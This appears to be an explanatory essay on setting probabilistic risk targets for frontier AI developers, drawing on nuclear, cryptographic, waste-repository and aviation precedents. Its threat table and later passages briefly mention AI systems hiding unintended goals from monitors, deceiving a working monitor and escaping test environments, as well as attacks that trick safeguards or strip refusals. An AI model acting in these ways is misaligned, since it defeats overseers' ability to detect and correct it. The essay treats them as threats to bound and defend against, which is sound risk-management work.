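These totals assume that installations fail independently. If one flaw made every copy of a model fail together, the chance of any failure could be as low as one in a million, but a failure would harm 600 customers at once.

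The target is better applied to a developer, covering all its models and copies, than to each installation or each model. A developer can meet a per-installation limit while adding customers indefinitely, so that limit does little to contain total risk. A per-model limit gives developers a reason to split one product into several. The public faces the risk from the whole industry, which no single developer can control, so a regulator has to track the total.

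The last row of the table is for marginal risk, which is the risk with the system minus the risk in some baseline without it. Absolute risk is the total risk with the system. The case for using marginal risk is that withholding a model prevents little harm if attackers can get the same help elsewhere. European transport regulators use a similar principle, requiring a new system to be at least as safe overall as existing ones.

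*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) found that AI developers use many baselines. Some compare a model with human performance or an earlier state of the world, and others with their own previous model or a competitor's. If the baseline moves with each release, every model can pass while the total risk keeps rising. Suppose each new model is 10% riskier than the last, the most the rule allows, and the first has a 0.05% chance of causing the failure event in a year. The eighth successor would have a 0.107% chance and exceed the 0.1% limit, although no release added more than 0.01 percentage points.

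A developer can prevent this drift by fixing the baseline at a date, such as the year before general-purpose AI models became widely available. But the comparison becomes more speculative each year, because nobody can observe how the world would have changed without AI. An absolute limit avoids that problem, so developers should use one to determine whether the target is met. The marginal figure is still useful for judging whether withholding a particular model would help.

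### The threats to include or exclude

The list of threats in an AI target needs at least seven entries.

| Threat | Example | What the target must settle |
|---|---|---|
| Random error | A model that usually gives the right instruction to a chemical plant gives a dangerous one | Whether the error counts if an operator should have noticed it |
| Unfamiliar inputs | An agent that learned on test networks meets hospital equipment it has never encountered | Which settings the bound covers |
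| Misuse | A user openly asks for help with a weapon and gets it | Which users and purposes count |
| Attack | Someone tricks the safeguards or steals the weights | How much skill, time and money the attacker has |
| Misaligned behaviour | The system pursues a goal its developer did not intend and hides this from monitors | Whether the evidence assumes that the system behaves the same way in tests |
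| Failed safeguards | A software update switches off a filter | Which safeguards may fail, and for how long |
| Later modification | A customer retrains the model and removes its refusals | Whose changes count |

It is often reasonable for a target to leave out some threats. The nuclear-weapon criteria cover malfunctions of the weapon before it receives the signal that prepares it for arming. They do not cover someone deliberately sending that signal, which other controls have to address. A developer could likewise exclude modification by customers if it never gives them access to the weights. But if it publishes the weights, excluding later modification leaves out one of the main ways the model could cause harm. The target should list every exclusion and who is responsible for it.

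The list includes safeguards because a target should limit residual risk, the risk that remains after safeguards are applied, rather than the risk of the model alone. The target should therefore apply to the whole AI system. For this reason, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) includes the tools, interfaces and supporting software around a model in the system. A model that can only answer questions poses a different risk from the same model with a web browser and a company's passwords.

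Threats can also combine. In 1964, a bomber carrying five nuclear weapons had an accident on an icy runway in Indiana, and the weapons went from extreme cold into an intense fire. Wolfgang notes that their designers had not anticipated this sequence. The Department of Defense's *DoD 3150.2-M* (1996) still acknowledged that credible combinations of abnormal conditions had not been tested extensively. The seven AI threats form 21 pairs, and some are easy to imagine, such as an attack while a filter is down.

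The list should cover training and testing too, because a model can cause harm before its release. An agent in training might escape its test environment, and a thief might steal an unreleased model. A target that covers only "deployment" would miss both. SB 53 defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, and excludes access given mainly for development or evaluation. Its definition of catastrophic risk is wider, covering risks from developing, storing and using a model. Large developers must also send summaries of their internal-use risk assessments to the state, normally every three months.

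### Separate limits for normal and abnormal conditions

The nuclear-weapon criteria take their name from Carl Walske, the defence official who issued them in 1968 to end the confusion over probabilities. They set one limit for the conditions that designers expect and another for accidents. Weaver and Wolfgang, both engineers at Sandia National Laboratories, report the same figures:

| Conditions | Highest permitted chance of a nuclear detonation |
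|---|---|
| Normal storage and operation | One in a billion per weapon lifetime |
| Abnormal conditions, such as a fire or crash | One in a million per exposure or accident |

In normal conditions, the weapon must remain fully reliable. In abnormal ones it may break, but it must not explode.

The accident limit is conditional, meaning that it applies to the chance of a detonation once an accident has happened, so it isn't directly comparable with the limit for normal conditions, which is 1,000 times lower. To get the risk over a weapon's lifetime, an analyst multiplies the accident limit by the chance of an accident. If a weapon has a 1% chance of being in one serious accident during its life, accidents can contribute a risk of 0.01 × one in a million, or one in 100 million, which is ten times the limit for normal conditions.

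The separation lets designers and commanders each answer for what they control. Designers decide how a bomb behaves in a fire but not how often aircraft crash. The day after a 1968 accident in Greenland, the US Air Force reduced its weapons' exposure to crashes by ending the flights that kept armed bombers constantly in the air.

An AI developer could use the same structure. The target would limit the chance of failure in a year of ordinary use. It might also require that a skilled team of attackers working for a month have no more than a one-in-1,000 chance of obtaining usable weapon instructions. The developer can test that claim without knowing how many such teams exist. A government with intelligence about attackers could then estimate the number. If it expected 20 independent attempts a year, the chance that at least one would succeed would be about 2%. The calculation fails if the teams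 share what they learn, because later attempts would then be more likely to succeed.

### Writing a threat that adapts

Unlike a fire, an attacker studies a bomb to find its weakest part and changes method after each failure. A target that lists known attacks therefore becomes outdated as soon as someone invents another. Cryptographers avoid this problem by assuming a limit on the attacker's resources and covering any method that stays within it.

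Their approach, called concrete security, sets the most resources an attacker may have and the highest chance of success that the designer will tolerate, as *A Quantitative Method for Evaluating Security Boundaries in Quantum Key Distribution* (2025) explains. One common measure is the number of "bits" of security. *Simulating Auxiliary Inputs, Revisited* (2015) defines a scheme as having k bits if every attacker with resources s has a chance of success below

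s × 2⁻ᵏ

where s is, roughly, the number of computing operations the attacker can perform. A million machines that each perform a trillion operations a second would complete about 2⁸⁰ operations in two weeks. Against a scheme with 128 bits of security, their chance of success would be below 2⁸⁰ × 2⁻¹²⁸ = 2⁻⁴⁸, or about one in 280 trillion. Against one with 80 bits, the formula gives a limit of 1, which is no protection at all. NIST's *Recommendation for Key Management* no longer considers 80 bits adequate.

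The guidance also sets a period of protection. Keylength's *Cryptographic Key Length Recommendation* summarises it as accepting 112 bits until 2030 and requiring at least 128 after that. These dates change as expectations about attackers change. NIST had planned to ban 112-bit public-key schemes from 2031, but according to NAESB, a North American energy standards body, it now intends to discourage 112-bit signature schemes after 2030 and ban them after 2035. It would also ban the 128-bit versions after 2035, because organisations need to move to methods that resist quantum computers.

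An AI target can describe an attacker in the same way:

> The bound covers any attack by a team of up to five specialists with six months, $1 million, 100,000 queries to the system and full knowledge of its safeguards, but without access to its weights. The team may change its method after each attempt and use any technique or tool that becomes available during those six months.

The numbers are placeholders. An advantage of setting the budget in money rather than computing operations is that the threat covered grows without anyone rewriting the target, because $1 million will buy more computing and better AI assistance next year. For misaligned behaviour, the AI system itself is the adaptive party, and its access takes the place of the budget. The target can state which tools and networks the system may use, how many copies may run at once and how long they may work without human review.

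The cryptographic precedent is more useful for writing AI targets than for verifying them. For a well-designed cipher, the best known attack is to try every key, so a cryptographer can calculate how much work an attack would take. Nobody can make that calculation for an AI model's safeguards. A developer can hire a team that matches the description, but if the team fails, that shows only that those five people did not find a way in. Cryptographic estimates have limits too. NIST warns that a new attack could leave an approved algorithm completely insecure, and that people often break the rules for generating and handling keys, which weakens their protection.

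### Threats that nobody has listed

Every list of threats will be incomplete, and Jackson and colleagues argue that this is a particular problem for AI. The methods that nuclear and aerospace engineers use to estimate risk assume that analysts can identify most kinds of failure in advance, but general-purpose AI systems work in open-ended settings and can fail in ways that hide the error. If the list omits the most likely cause of disaster, the calculated probability will be far too low.

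Jackson and colleagues describe a systematic method from Wisakanto and co-workers for identifying threats. Analysts examine a system's capabilities, its knowledge, its means of acting and the areas of life it could affect. They trace paths forward from the system to possible harms, and backward from harms to the system features that could cause them. This should find more threats than starting from a few familiar scenarios, but it cannot prove that none are missing.

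Nuclear weapon engineers at Sandia concluded that there were too many possible accidents to analyse one by one, so they made safety less dependent on listing them by designing parts that fail safely. One of these, a "weak link", is a component that the weapon needs in order to detonate. It stops working at a temperature well below the one at which the protective barriers fail, so engineers do not need to predict what starts a fire. The AI equivalent might be an agent whose access to outside networks ends automatically unless a monitoring system keeps renewing it. The agent would lose access whether the monitor crashed, an attacker disabled it or an update broke it. This protects only against failures that stop the renewals, so it would not help if the agent deceived a working monitor.

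Some threats will be missing from the list. One way to account for them is to reserve part of the permitted probability. With a limit of 0.1%, for example, the developer might have to show that all listed threats together contribute no more than 0.07%, leaving 0.03% for everything else. Past incidents are a rough guide to the size of the reserve. If six of a developer's last 20 safety incidents had causes that were missing from its list, it would be hard to justify reserving less than 30% of the limit. The guide is rough because minor incidents may have different causes from catastrophes. Reserving probability also does not make an unlisted threat less likely.

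Alternatively, the developer can make a conditional claim, such as "the risk from the threats listed here is below 0.1%". Shaffer's definition of a viable population has this form. According to slides from Sandia National Laboratories, its president, Morgan Sparks, used a similar condition in 1977 when he described the goal as a "vanishingly small risk" of detonation in "any credible abnormal environments". The word "credible" weakens this condition, because the people who judge which accidents are credible may have failed to anticipate the last one.

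A conditional claim is easier to support with evidence, and it can fairly be used to judge whether a developer dealt with the threats it knew about. It is a poor basis for deciding whether to release a system, because people also face the unlisted threats. For that decision, the target should cover all causes and include a reserve, and the developer should explain how it chose the reserve's size.

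## Choosing the time horizon

A 1% chance of failure is a strict limit over 1,000 years and a loose one over a month, so a drafter has to choose the probability and the horizon together. If the failure rate is constant, the survival formula converts a limit over one horizon into the equivalent limit over another. The table gives the chance of at least one failure at four constant rates. The first two are the rates that Shaffer's target and the grizzly bear criterion allow.

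| Failure rate per year | Within 1 year | Within 10 years | Within 100 years | Within 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% |
| 5.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.05% | 0.5% | 5% | 40% |
| 10⁻³ | 0.1% | 1% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 10⁻² | 1% | 9.5% | 63% | Over 99.99% |

At a failure rate of 10⁻³ a year, the average wait for a failure is 1,000 years, but the system has a 63% chance of failing before then, because a few very long waits pull up the average.

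If 1,000 copies of a system run for a year and fail independently, they accumulate as much exposure as one copy running for 1,000 years. At the failure rate that Shaffer's target allows, the chance of at least one failure in that year is 1% with 1,000 copies and 63% with 100,000.

The number of copies may also grow during the horizon. Suppose each copy has a one-in-10-million chance of failing in a year. A developer that runs 1,000 copies for ten years has a 0.1% chance of at least one failure. If it starts with 1,000 and doubles the number every year, the chance is 9.7%, and about half of that risk comes from the final year. Basing a ten-year target on today's number of copies would greatly understate the risk. This is another reason to apply the target to all the copies together.

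### Horizons without an end

Some failures, such as human extinction, would be as bad in 1,000 years as they would be today, which suggests a target with no end date. A system with a constant failure rate λ can't meet such a target, because its chance of surviving to time T is e^(−λT), which approaches zero as T grows, however small λ is. A system has a nonzero chance of never failing only if its failure rate falls fast enough that the total accumulated over all time is finite.

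Suppose the rate starts at λ₀ and halves every τ years:

λ(t) = λ₀ exp(−t ln 2 / τ)

The area under exp(−at) from zero onwards is 1/a. Here a is ln 2 / τ, so the accumulated rate over all time is

H(∞) = λ₀τ / ln 2

With λ₀ = 0.001 a year and τ = 10 years, H is 0.01 / 0.693, or 0.0144, and the chance of ever failing is 1.4%. The first decade contributes 0.0072 to H, and each later decade contributes half as much as the one before. If the rate had stayed at 0.001 a year, the chance of failure would have reached 1.4% in less than 15 years.

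The result depends on the failure rate starting to fall soon and continuing to fall. If the rate stays at 0.001 for 50 years before it begins to halve, the chance of ever failing rises to 6.2%. If it starts falling at once but levels off at 10⁻⁵ after about 66 years, the system then has about a 1% chance of failing in every further 1,000 years. Failure is again certain eventually.

A failure rate can even fall forever and still make failure certain eventually. Suppose the first halving takes ten years and each later one takes twice as long as the one before. The accumulated rate then has no upper limit. With the same starting rate, though, the chance of failure would take about 10³¹ years to reach 50%. "Forever" is therefore a poor word for a target, because it distinguishes between cases whose difference has no practical importance. A long but finite horizon is easier to interpret.

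### Whether the risk will fall

The philosopher Toby Ord applies this reasoning to humanity as a whole in *The Precipice* (2020). He defines an existential risk as one that threatens to destroy humanity's long-term potential, for example through extinction or an unrecoverable collapse. He uses "existential security" for a state in which that risk is low and stays low. The essay *what is existential security* quotes his numerical example. At a constant risk of 1% per century, humanity would last another 100 centuries on average. If the risk instead fell by a tenth each century, to 0.9%, then 0.81% and so on, humanity would have about a 90% chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe.

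Ord describes the total as a risk budget that humanity has to share across all future generations. In his example, the present century uses about a tenth of it. He thinks a continuing fall in risk may be easier to achieve than it appears, since better institutions or a better understanding of the risks would reduce the danger in many centuries at once. Humanity might also run out of dangerous technologies to invent.

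The essay points out that the annual risk can stop falling once it is small enough. If humanity has at most a trillion years before some physical limit, such as the death of the last stars, a constant risk of one in 100 trillion a year adds up to at most about 1%.

In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad doubts that we have good reasons to expect such a fall in risk. People who think existential risk is high today usually blame powerful new technologies. Future technologies will be even more powerful, so the same reasoning suggests the risk will rise. To resist that conclusion, they need to explain how humanity will learn to control its inventions.

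One proposed explanation for why the risk would fall is that humanity will become wiser. Thorstad replies that its supporters rarely say how this would happen or how much it would reduce the risk. He considers whether nations might unite and begin to protect everyone's interests. For a country with 5% of the world's people, uniting would make the population it protects 20 times as large. For the two largest countries, which each have more than 15%, that population would grow to less than seven times its current size. He accepts that this could help, but the risk would need to fall by much more than a factor of 20.

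A second explanation comes from an economic model by Leopold Aschenbrenner, in which people care less about extra consumption and more about survival as they become richer. A society that allocates its resources well therefore eventually spends enough on safety to push the risk towards zero. Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments available, but he objects that the model treats consumption as the source of danger, when most of the feared risks come from technology. Safety research can also create risks, since a technology for deflecting asteroids away from Earth could deflect them towards it. Countries may also spend too little on safety, because each would prefer the others to pay.

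The chance of survival depends on how soon the risk falls, as well as on whether it eventually does. Thorstad imagines a person with a 20% chance of dying each day. A great effort to survive is worthwhile if the danger lasts a weekend, but if it lasts a year, the person will almost certainly die whatever happens. At a risk of 20% per century, humanity would have a 64% chance of surviving to reach safety if the danger lasted two centuries, and an 11% chance if it lasted ten.

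These objections put the burden of proof on anyone who relies on a fall in risk. They do not show that the risk will stay high, and Thorstad sets aside the possibility that AI itself might end the dangerous period. An AI developer has the same problem on a smaller scale. Suppose that more capable models would, with unchanged safeguards, make its failure rate 50% higher each year. To halve the rate every ten years, the developer's new safeguards would have to remove about 38% of the remaining risk every year. A target should not assume such progress. It can lower the permitted rate on a schedule and require the developer to show at each step that the actual rate is within the new limit.

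### Radioactive waste

Regulators of radioactive waste have written targets for periods longer than recorded history. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued a rule in 1985 that covers the first 10,000 years after a repository closes. EPA's *40 CFR Part 191* (2011) sets two limits on the total radioactive material that escapes in that time:

| Total release over 10,000 years | Permitted probability |
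|---|---|
| More than the limit calculated from the rule's table | Less than 1 in 10 |
| More than ten times that limit | Less than 1 in 1,000 |

Both limits apply to cumulative releases, so a repository operator cannot comply by leaking slowly. The rule states that performance over such a period cannot be proved in the ordinary sense of the word, so it requires a "reasonable expectation" based on the record before the regulator.

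Analysts also need to know which events they may ignore. Guidance in EPA's *Appendix C to Part 191*, which does not bind the agencies that apply the rule, lets them leave out any category of event with less than a one-in-10,000 chance of occurring over the 10,000 years, an average of one in 100 million a year. This cut-off keeps the work manageable, but the omitted probabilities can add up. If analysts left out 100 unrelated categories that each fell just below the cut-off, the chance that at least one would occur would be nearly 1%, ten times the rule's stricter probability limit. A drafter who uses a similar cut-off should also limit the total probability of everything left out.

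Human behaviour is harder to predict than geology. Someone who has never heard of the repository might drill into it while looking for oil. Under the guidance, analysts can treat such exploratory drilling as the worst intrusion they need to consider, and they need not assume more than 30 boreholes per square kilometre over 10,000 years near sedimentary rock, or three elsewhere. Even at three, if drilling is random, a repository of one square kilometre has a 95% chance of at least one borehole. The designers therefore have to plan for accidental intrusion, but they can ignore anyone who digs up the waste on purpose.

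The rule also allows analysts to count on guards, maintenance and clean-up at a site for only 100 years after disposal, or 1% of the horizon. Under the guidance, they may assume that warning signs and archives reduce accidental drilling beyond that period, but never that they eliminate it. An operator must also use several kinds of barrier, both natural and engineered.

The safety standard for the proposed nuclear waste repository at Yucca Mountain in Nevada has a longer horizon. EPA's 2001 standard limited the radiation dose to a highly exposed local resident to 15 millirem a year for 10,000 years. According to EPA, the National Academy of Sciences had recommended in 1995 that the standard cover the time of greatest risk. A federal court ruled in 2004 that stopping at 10,000 years was inconsistent with that recommendation. EPA (2008) kept the original limit and added a limit of 100 millirem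 a year for the period from 10,000 to one million years after disposal.

The permitted dose becomes more than six times higher at the point where the forecast becomes less certain, whereas an endless horizon requires a falling rate. It is also a different kind of limit, since it caps the annual dose but not the total over a million years. The Department of Energy must still consider climate change, earthquakes, volcanoes and corrosion over the whole period, according to *Environmental Protection* magazine's *Yucca Mountain Standards Cover Longer Term Exposure* (2008). But the Academy found no scientific basis for predicting human behaviour thousands of years ahead, as the Congressional Research Service's *EPA's Final Health and Safety Standard for Yucca Mountain* reports.

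The court's decision suggests a useful test for AI targets, which is whether the time horizon includes the period when the danger peaks. A target with a shorter horizon can be falsely reassuring. For example, if a developer plans to give its agents control of power grids in three years, a 12-month target for its present chatbot omits the period that matters most.

### How one repository met a 10,000-year target

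The Department of Energy runs the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant (WIPP) in New Mexico, which has received radioactive waste since 1999. The department applied for certification in 1996, and EPA certified the plant under the 10,000-year rule in 1998. EPA's *WIPP Certification and Recertification* identifies a probabilistic model called a performance assessment as a central requirement for the original certification and every renewal.

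In a performance assessment, analysts identify the events and processes that could affect the repository, work out what each would do to the barriers, and estimate the resulting releases and their uncertainty. They combine the results into a curve that gives the probability of exceeding each size of release. Compliance requires the curve to stay below the rule's two limits. For example, if the analysts simulated 10,000 equally likely futures, fewer than 1,000 could exceed the release limit and fewer than ten could exceed ten times that limit. DOE's *Title 40 CFR Part 191*, part of its 2014 application, compares the department's average results with the limits at those two probabilities.

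EPA's guidance lets analysts include uncertainty about the model's inputs in a single curve, which can hide the difference between probability and confidence. A 1% chance of a large release may mean that experts agree on 1%, or that they think the chance is probably zero but might, with one-in-20 odds, be 20%. Further research could resolve the uncertainty in the second case but would do little in the first. EPA's 2022 decision partly addresses this by discussing how sensitive the results are to particular assumptions, such as how easily plutonium and similar elements dissolve.

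More than 25 years of operation at the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant can't confirm a claim about 10,000 years, especially since that period begins only after disposal. The claim depends on geology, chemistry and assumptions about drilling, so the periodic renewals matter as much as the original certificate. The Department of Energy has to reapply every few years, with current information, until the plant closes. EPA recertified the plant in 2006, 2010, 2017 and 2022.

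But the renewals have become slower. EPA took less than two years to decide on each of the first two and more than three years on each of the next two. In 2023 it also agreed to a later deadline for the next application, now due by 26 November 2026, more than seven and a half years after the previous one. Salt beds change little in that time, but an AI developer might release and retire several models before a review of that length ended.

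### Versions, successions and organisations

AI developers often replace a model within months, so a ten-year target will probably outlast any one model. A drafter can define "the system" as one version, a succession of versions or the organisation that maintains them.

A target for one version is the easiest to test because that version exists. But it doesn't account for how risk accumulates across versions. Suppose a developer releases a new version every six months, completely replaces the old one, and estimates that the first version has a 1% chance of causing the failure event while in service.

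| Change in risk with each new version | Chance of failure over ten years (20 versions) | Chance if releases never stop |
|---|---|---|
| Halves | 2% | 2% |
| Falls by a tenth | 8% | 10% |
| Stays the same | 18% | 100% |
| Rises by a tenth | 44% | 100% |

The second row uses the same arithmetic as Ord's example, with versions in place of centuries. In the third row, every version meets a target of 99%, yet the public faces almost a one-in-five chance of a failure within the decade. To keep the ten-year risk at 1%, each of the 20 versions would need a failure probability of about 0.05%.

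These figures assume that the versions fail independently. A flaw that passes from each version to the next would change them, because one version's survival would then be evidence about its successors. The table also assumes that replaced versions disappear. If someone steals a model's weights or the developer publishes them, copies can remain in use long after the official service ends. A target for a succession should therefore count failures by every version the developer has trained, including retired ones.

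Conservation biologists sometimes measure time horizons in generations, and AI developers could measure them in model versions. This suits risks that arise each time someone trains a stronger model. But a horizon of 20 versions lasts ten years if the developer releases one every six months, and only a little over three years if it releases one every two months, so faster releases would shorten the public's protection. Drafters can avoid this by using calendar time and requiring a new estimate for each version.

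A target for the organisation also covers the risk that people will stop maintaining the safeguards. A company may go bankrupt, be sold or lose interest in an old product. Suppose its systems have a failure rate of 0.05% a year while staff monitor and repair them, and 5% a year once that work stops. If there is a 2% chance each year that the work stops for good, the chance of failure over ten years is 4.4%. If maintenance were certain to continue, it would be 0.5%, so nearly nine-tenths of the risk comes from the possibility of maintenance ending.

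An outsider can check whether a company has set aside money for monitoring, whether a successor would inherit its duties, and whether its systems shut down when monitoring stops, though nobody can test how the company will behave in ten years. Shutdown is the most convincing of the three because it does not require the company to survive. It follows the same reasoning as the waste rule, which limits reliance on guards to 100 years, but it cannot help with copies that the company no longer controls.

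### Short renewals within a long horizon

The main reason to choose a short horizon is that evidence is limited. A few months of data support only a short forecast, as the work on animal populations showed, and a model that doesn't exist yet can't be tested. A one-year target also gives an assessor a result while the people responsible are still in their jobs.

When a short-horizon target is renewed repeatedly, the total risk keeps growing even if the developer passes every review. A developer that stays at a limit of 0.1% a year will have run a total risk of about 1% after ten years and 5% after 50. If the limit is 1% a year, the total after 50 years is 39%. Short horizons can also miss delayed harm. If a thief takes a model in November and uses it in an attack two years later, the failure counts against neither year's target unless the drafter assigns it to the year of the theft.

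A long horizon includes this accumulation, but developers can evade the limit in a different way. A developer limited to a 1% risk over ten years could take all of that risk in the first month and promise to be more careful afterwards. Nobody could check that promise until after the risk had been taken.

The practical answer is to set a long limit, a separate limit for each year, and frequent reviews. For an AI developer, ten years is a reasonable first choice, since it includes many versions and most slow-moving plots without requiring forecasts for distant generations. The horizon in the target might read:

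> There must be at most a 1% probability that any version the developer trains, including retired or stolen versions, causes the failure event over the next ten years. No single year may contribute more than 0.2 percentage points. The developer must re-estimate the probability before each major release and at least once a year, counting the risk already run since the ten years began. The evidence may rely on staff monitoring only for systems that shut down when monitoring stops.

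The numbers are again placeholders. If the developer ran a risk of 0.15% in each of the first four years, it would have 0.4% left for the remaining six, or about 0.07% a year.

A limit that ignores past risk is effectively a one-year limit, because the developer receives a new risk allowance at every review. Some developers will object that if four years have gone by without a failure, the danger in those years is over and only future risk should affect today's decision. That is correct for deciding whether a particular system is safe enough to run tomorrow, but not for enforcing a limit that covers many years.

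The same problem returns after ten years, when someone has to set the next limit. If the limit stays at 1% per decade, the total allowed risk keeps growing. Halving the limit each decade keeps the total below 2%, but the developer must then show an improvement for every new limit that nobody could have verified at the start.

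## Choosing the probability and dividing it among causes

A drafter replacing the placeholder limits in the last example has to decide how much risk the public should bear and how much of it each cause may contribute. The acceptable total depends on values as well as evidence. Dividing it among causes is mostly arithmetic, but a wrong assumption about independence can make the answer too low by a factor of 1,000 or more.

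### Borrowing a limit

Most regulators seem to have copied their limits from another industry or country, according to Koessler and colleagues. Some looked at the risks people accept in everyday activities such as driving, and a few compared costs with benefits. Many regulators now use the same limit for individuals, a one-in-a-million chance of death per year. They agree much less about accidents that kill many people at once. For an accident with 1,000 deaths, the acceptable annual probability ranges from one in a million, in British rules for transporting dangerous substances, to one in 100 billion, in Swiss rules for fixed installations and tunnels.

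Borrowing a limit from an older technology assumes that the new one brings similar benefits. US nuclear regulators compared nuclear power with coal because coal was the competing way to generate electricity. General-purpose AI has no such obvious technology to compare it with.

Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer and pioneer of probabilistic risk analysis, based his proposed risk limits for nuclear power on the risks of everyday life. Khlaaf and Myers West, in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, quote him as proposing an upper limit of 10⁻⁴ deaths per person per year, about the risk of routine living, and a design target of 10⁻⁸, about a hundredth of the smallest natural risk that everyone faces. The quotation also gives the design target as 0.1 deaths per year per million people, which is 10⁻⁷, ten times higher. Such discrepancies are easy to miss in very small numbers,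 so a drafter should write each limit in two ways and check that they agree.

Using everyday risks as a guide assumes that people understand those risks and accept them freely. A driver chooses to drive, but someone killed by a pathogen that an AI system helped design had no choice about the risk.

The limit for individuals also limits the risk of human extinction from AI. Extinction would kill everyone, so its yearly probability is part of each person's yearly risk of death. If a regulator allows AI to add at most one in a million to that risk, it cannot allow a yearly probability of extinction from AI above one in a million, even if it gives no weight to future generations.

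Nuclear regulators set limits at several points in the chain of events from a fault to a death. The American and French figures below come from Behrens and Özcan, in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, and the British ones from Koessler and colleagues.

| Event | Country | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Damage to the reactor core | United States | 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year |
| Damage to the reactor core | France | 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year |
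| Large release of radioactive material | United States | 1 in a million per reactor-year |
| Death of a member of the public | United Kingdom | Unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year, broadly acceptable below 1 in a million |

If 100 American reactors ran exactly at the limit for core damage, the country could expect one such accident a century. The limit for a large release is 100 times stricter, so at those reactors the containment building and other barriers would have to prevent a large release in 99 out of 100 core-damage accidents. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission also has public health goals, under which a plant should add no more than 0.1% to its neighbours' existing risks of accidental death and fatal cancer. Because these goals are relative, they become stricter as the existing risks fall.

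### Weighing harm, cost and benefit

A drafter can also start from expected harm, the probability of each outcome multiplied by its severity. Anterola and colleagues do this for AI misuse. For each kind of attack, they multiply together the number of attempts a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the average harm from a success, then subtract the harm expected without AI. Suppose AI raises the number of attempts from 100 to 150 and the chance of success from 2% to 3%, and each success costs $10 million. Expected harm rises from $20 million to $45 million a year, so AI adds $25 million.

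The acceptable probability of a failure is the acceptable expected harm divided by the cost of the failure. If society accepts an expected loss of $1 million a year from one developer, the acceptable yearly probability is 0.1% for a $1 billion failure and 0.001% for a $100 billion failure.

Measured by expected harm, one accident that kills 1,000 people is as bad as 1,000 accidents that kill one person each. Some regulators are stricter about large accidents. The Dutch nuclear limit for an accident that kills 10 × N people is 10⁻⁵/N² a year, so the limit is 100 times lower for an accident that kills ten times as many people.

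| Deaths in one accident | Highest permitted probability per year | Expected deaths per year at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.0001 |
| 100 | 1 in 10 million | 0.00001 |
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 0.000001 |

One reason for extra strictness is that a disaster large enough to disable hospitals or governments also destroys the means of recovery. But the formula gives absurd results for the largest disasters. For eight billion deaths, the annual limit would be about 1 in 6 × 10²², which no evidence could support.

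At a smaller scale, the Dutch rule provides a check on the 0.1% limit in the earlier AI examples. For 50 deaths, the rule permits a chance of one in 2.5 million a year, so the 0.1% limit is 2,500 times looser. The comparison is rough because the AI target also counts injuries and property losses. A drafter might defend the looser limit by arguing that a developer serving the whole world is more like thousands of power stations than one, but would then have to show that the developer provides benefits on that scale.

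Maritime regulators are among the few who have used cost-benefit analysis systematically. They estimated aviation's benefit per death it causes, measuring benefit by company revenue, and applied the same ratio to shipping. Koessler and colleagues point out that revenue would miss many of AI's benefits, such as basic scientific advances. Ziosi and colleagues add that cost-benefit analysis works poorly when uncertainty is high and harms are hard to quantify. It also assumes that a gain to one group can make up for a loss to another.

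Many industries set an upper and a lower limit on risk instead of relying on a single number. A risk above the upper limit is unacceptable whatever it would cost to reduce, and a risk below the lower limit needs no further reduction. Between the limits, the operator must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which means reducing it until the cost of the next measure would be grossly disproportionate to its benefit. The principle comes from a British law of 1974.

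Suppose the limits for an AI developer are 0.1% and 0.001% a year, its estimated risk is 0.05% a year, and a failure would cost $20 billion. A new monitoring system that halved the risk would reduce expected losses by $5 million a year (0.025% of $20 billion). If the system cost $8 million a year, it would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test, but ALARP would probably require it because $8 million is not grossly more than $5 million. ALARP would not require the system if it cost $100 million a year.

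Critics say that "grossly" is vague and that the principle encourages excessive caution and stifles innovation. ALARP also depends on an outsider being able to check the costs, since a developer has a reason to exaggerate them. It still suits AI better than a single limit, because a developer must keep adopting affordable new safeguards after meeting the upper limit.

### Where one in a billion per flight-hour comes from

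US aviation guidance requires catastrophic failures to be so unlikely that nobody expects one during the entire operational life of all aircraft of one type. Rushby (2009), in *Software Verification and System Assurance*, shows how this becomes a number. He imagines a type with 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years:

100 × 3,000 × 33 ≈ 10⁷ flight-hours

If the whole fleet may have about one catastrophic failure in that time, the permitted rate is 10⁻⁷ per flight-hour. Suppose engineers then find ten potentially catastrophic failure conditions in each of ten subsystems. Dividing the rate equally among these 100 conditions gives

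10⁻⁷ / 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight-hour

An average of one failure only loosely fits the phrase "not expected". If all 100 conditions were exactly at the limit, the fleet would have a 63% chance of at least one catastrophic failure. With 1,000 aircraft instead of 100, it would average ten failures. The limit therefore achieves the stated goal only if most conditions are much rarer than it allows.

The 10⁻⁹ limit applies to each failure condition, while the limit for the whole aircraft is 10⁻⁷. A regulator who demanded "the aviation standard" of 10⁻⁹ for an entire AI system would be setting a limit 100 times stricter than this calculation gives for an entire aircraft. Less serious failures have looser limits. Rushby gives about 10⁻⁵ per flight-hour for "major" failures and infers about 10⁻⁷ for "hazardous" ones.

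An AI developer can follow the same steps. Suppose it wants at most a 1% chance of the failure event over ten years, expects to run 100,000 copies throughout, and has identified 20 possible causes. The exposure is a million copy-years, so the permitted rate is 0.01 / 10⁶, or 10⁻⁸ per copy-year, and an equal share for each cause is 5 × 10⁻¹⁰. Ordinary testing could not measure a rate that low. The calculation also assumes that copies fail independently. For a flaw that every copy shares, the developer should instead limit the probability that the flaw exists and that anyone triggers it.

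### Failures per demand and failures per hour

Some safety equipment runs all the time and some acts only in an emergency, so the two kinds need different measures. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, defines four safety integrity levels and gives each level two ranges, one for each kind of equipment.

| Safety integrity level | Average probability of failure on demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
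|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

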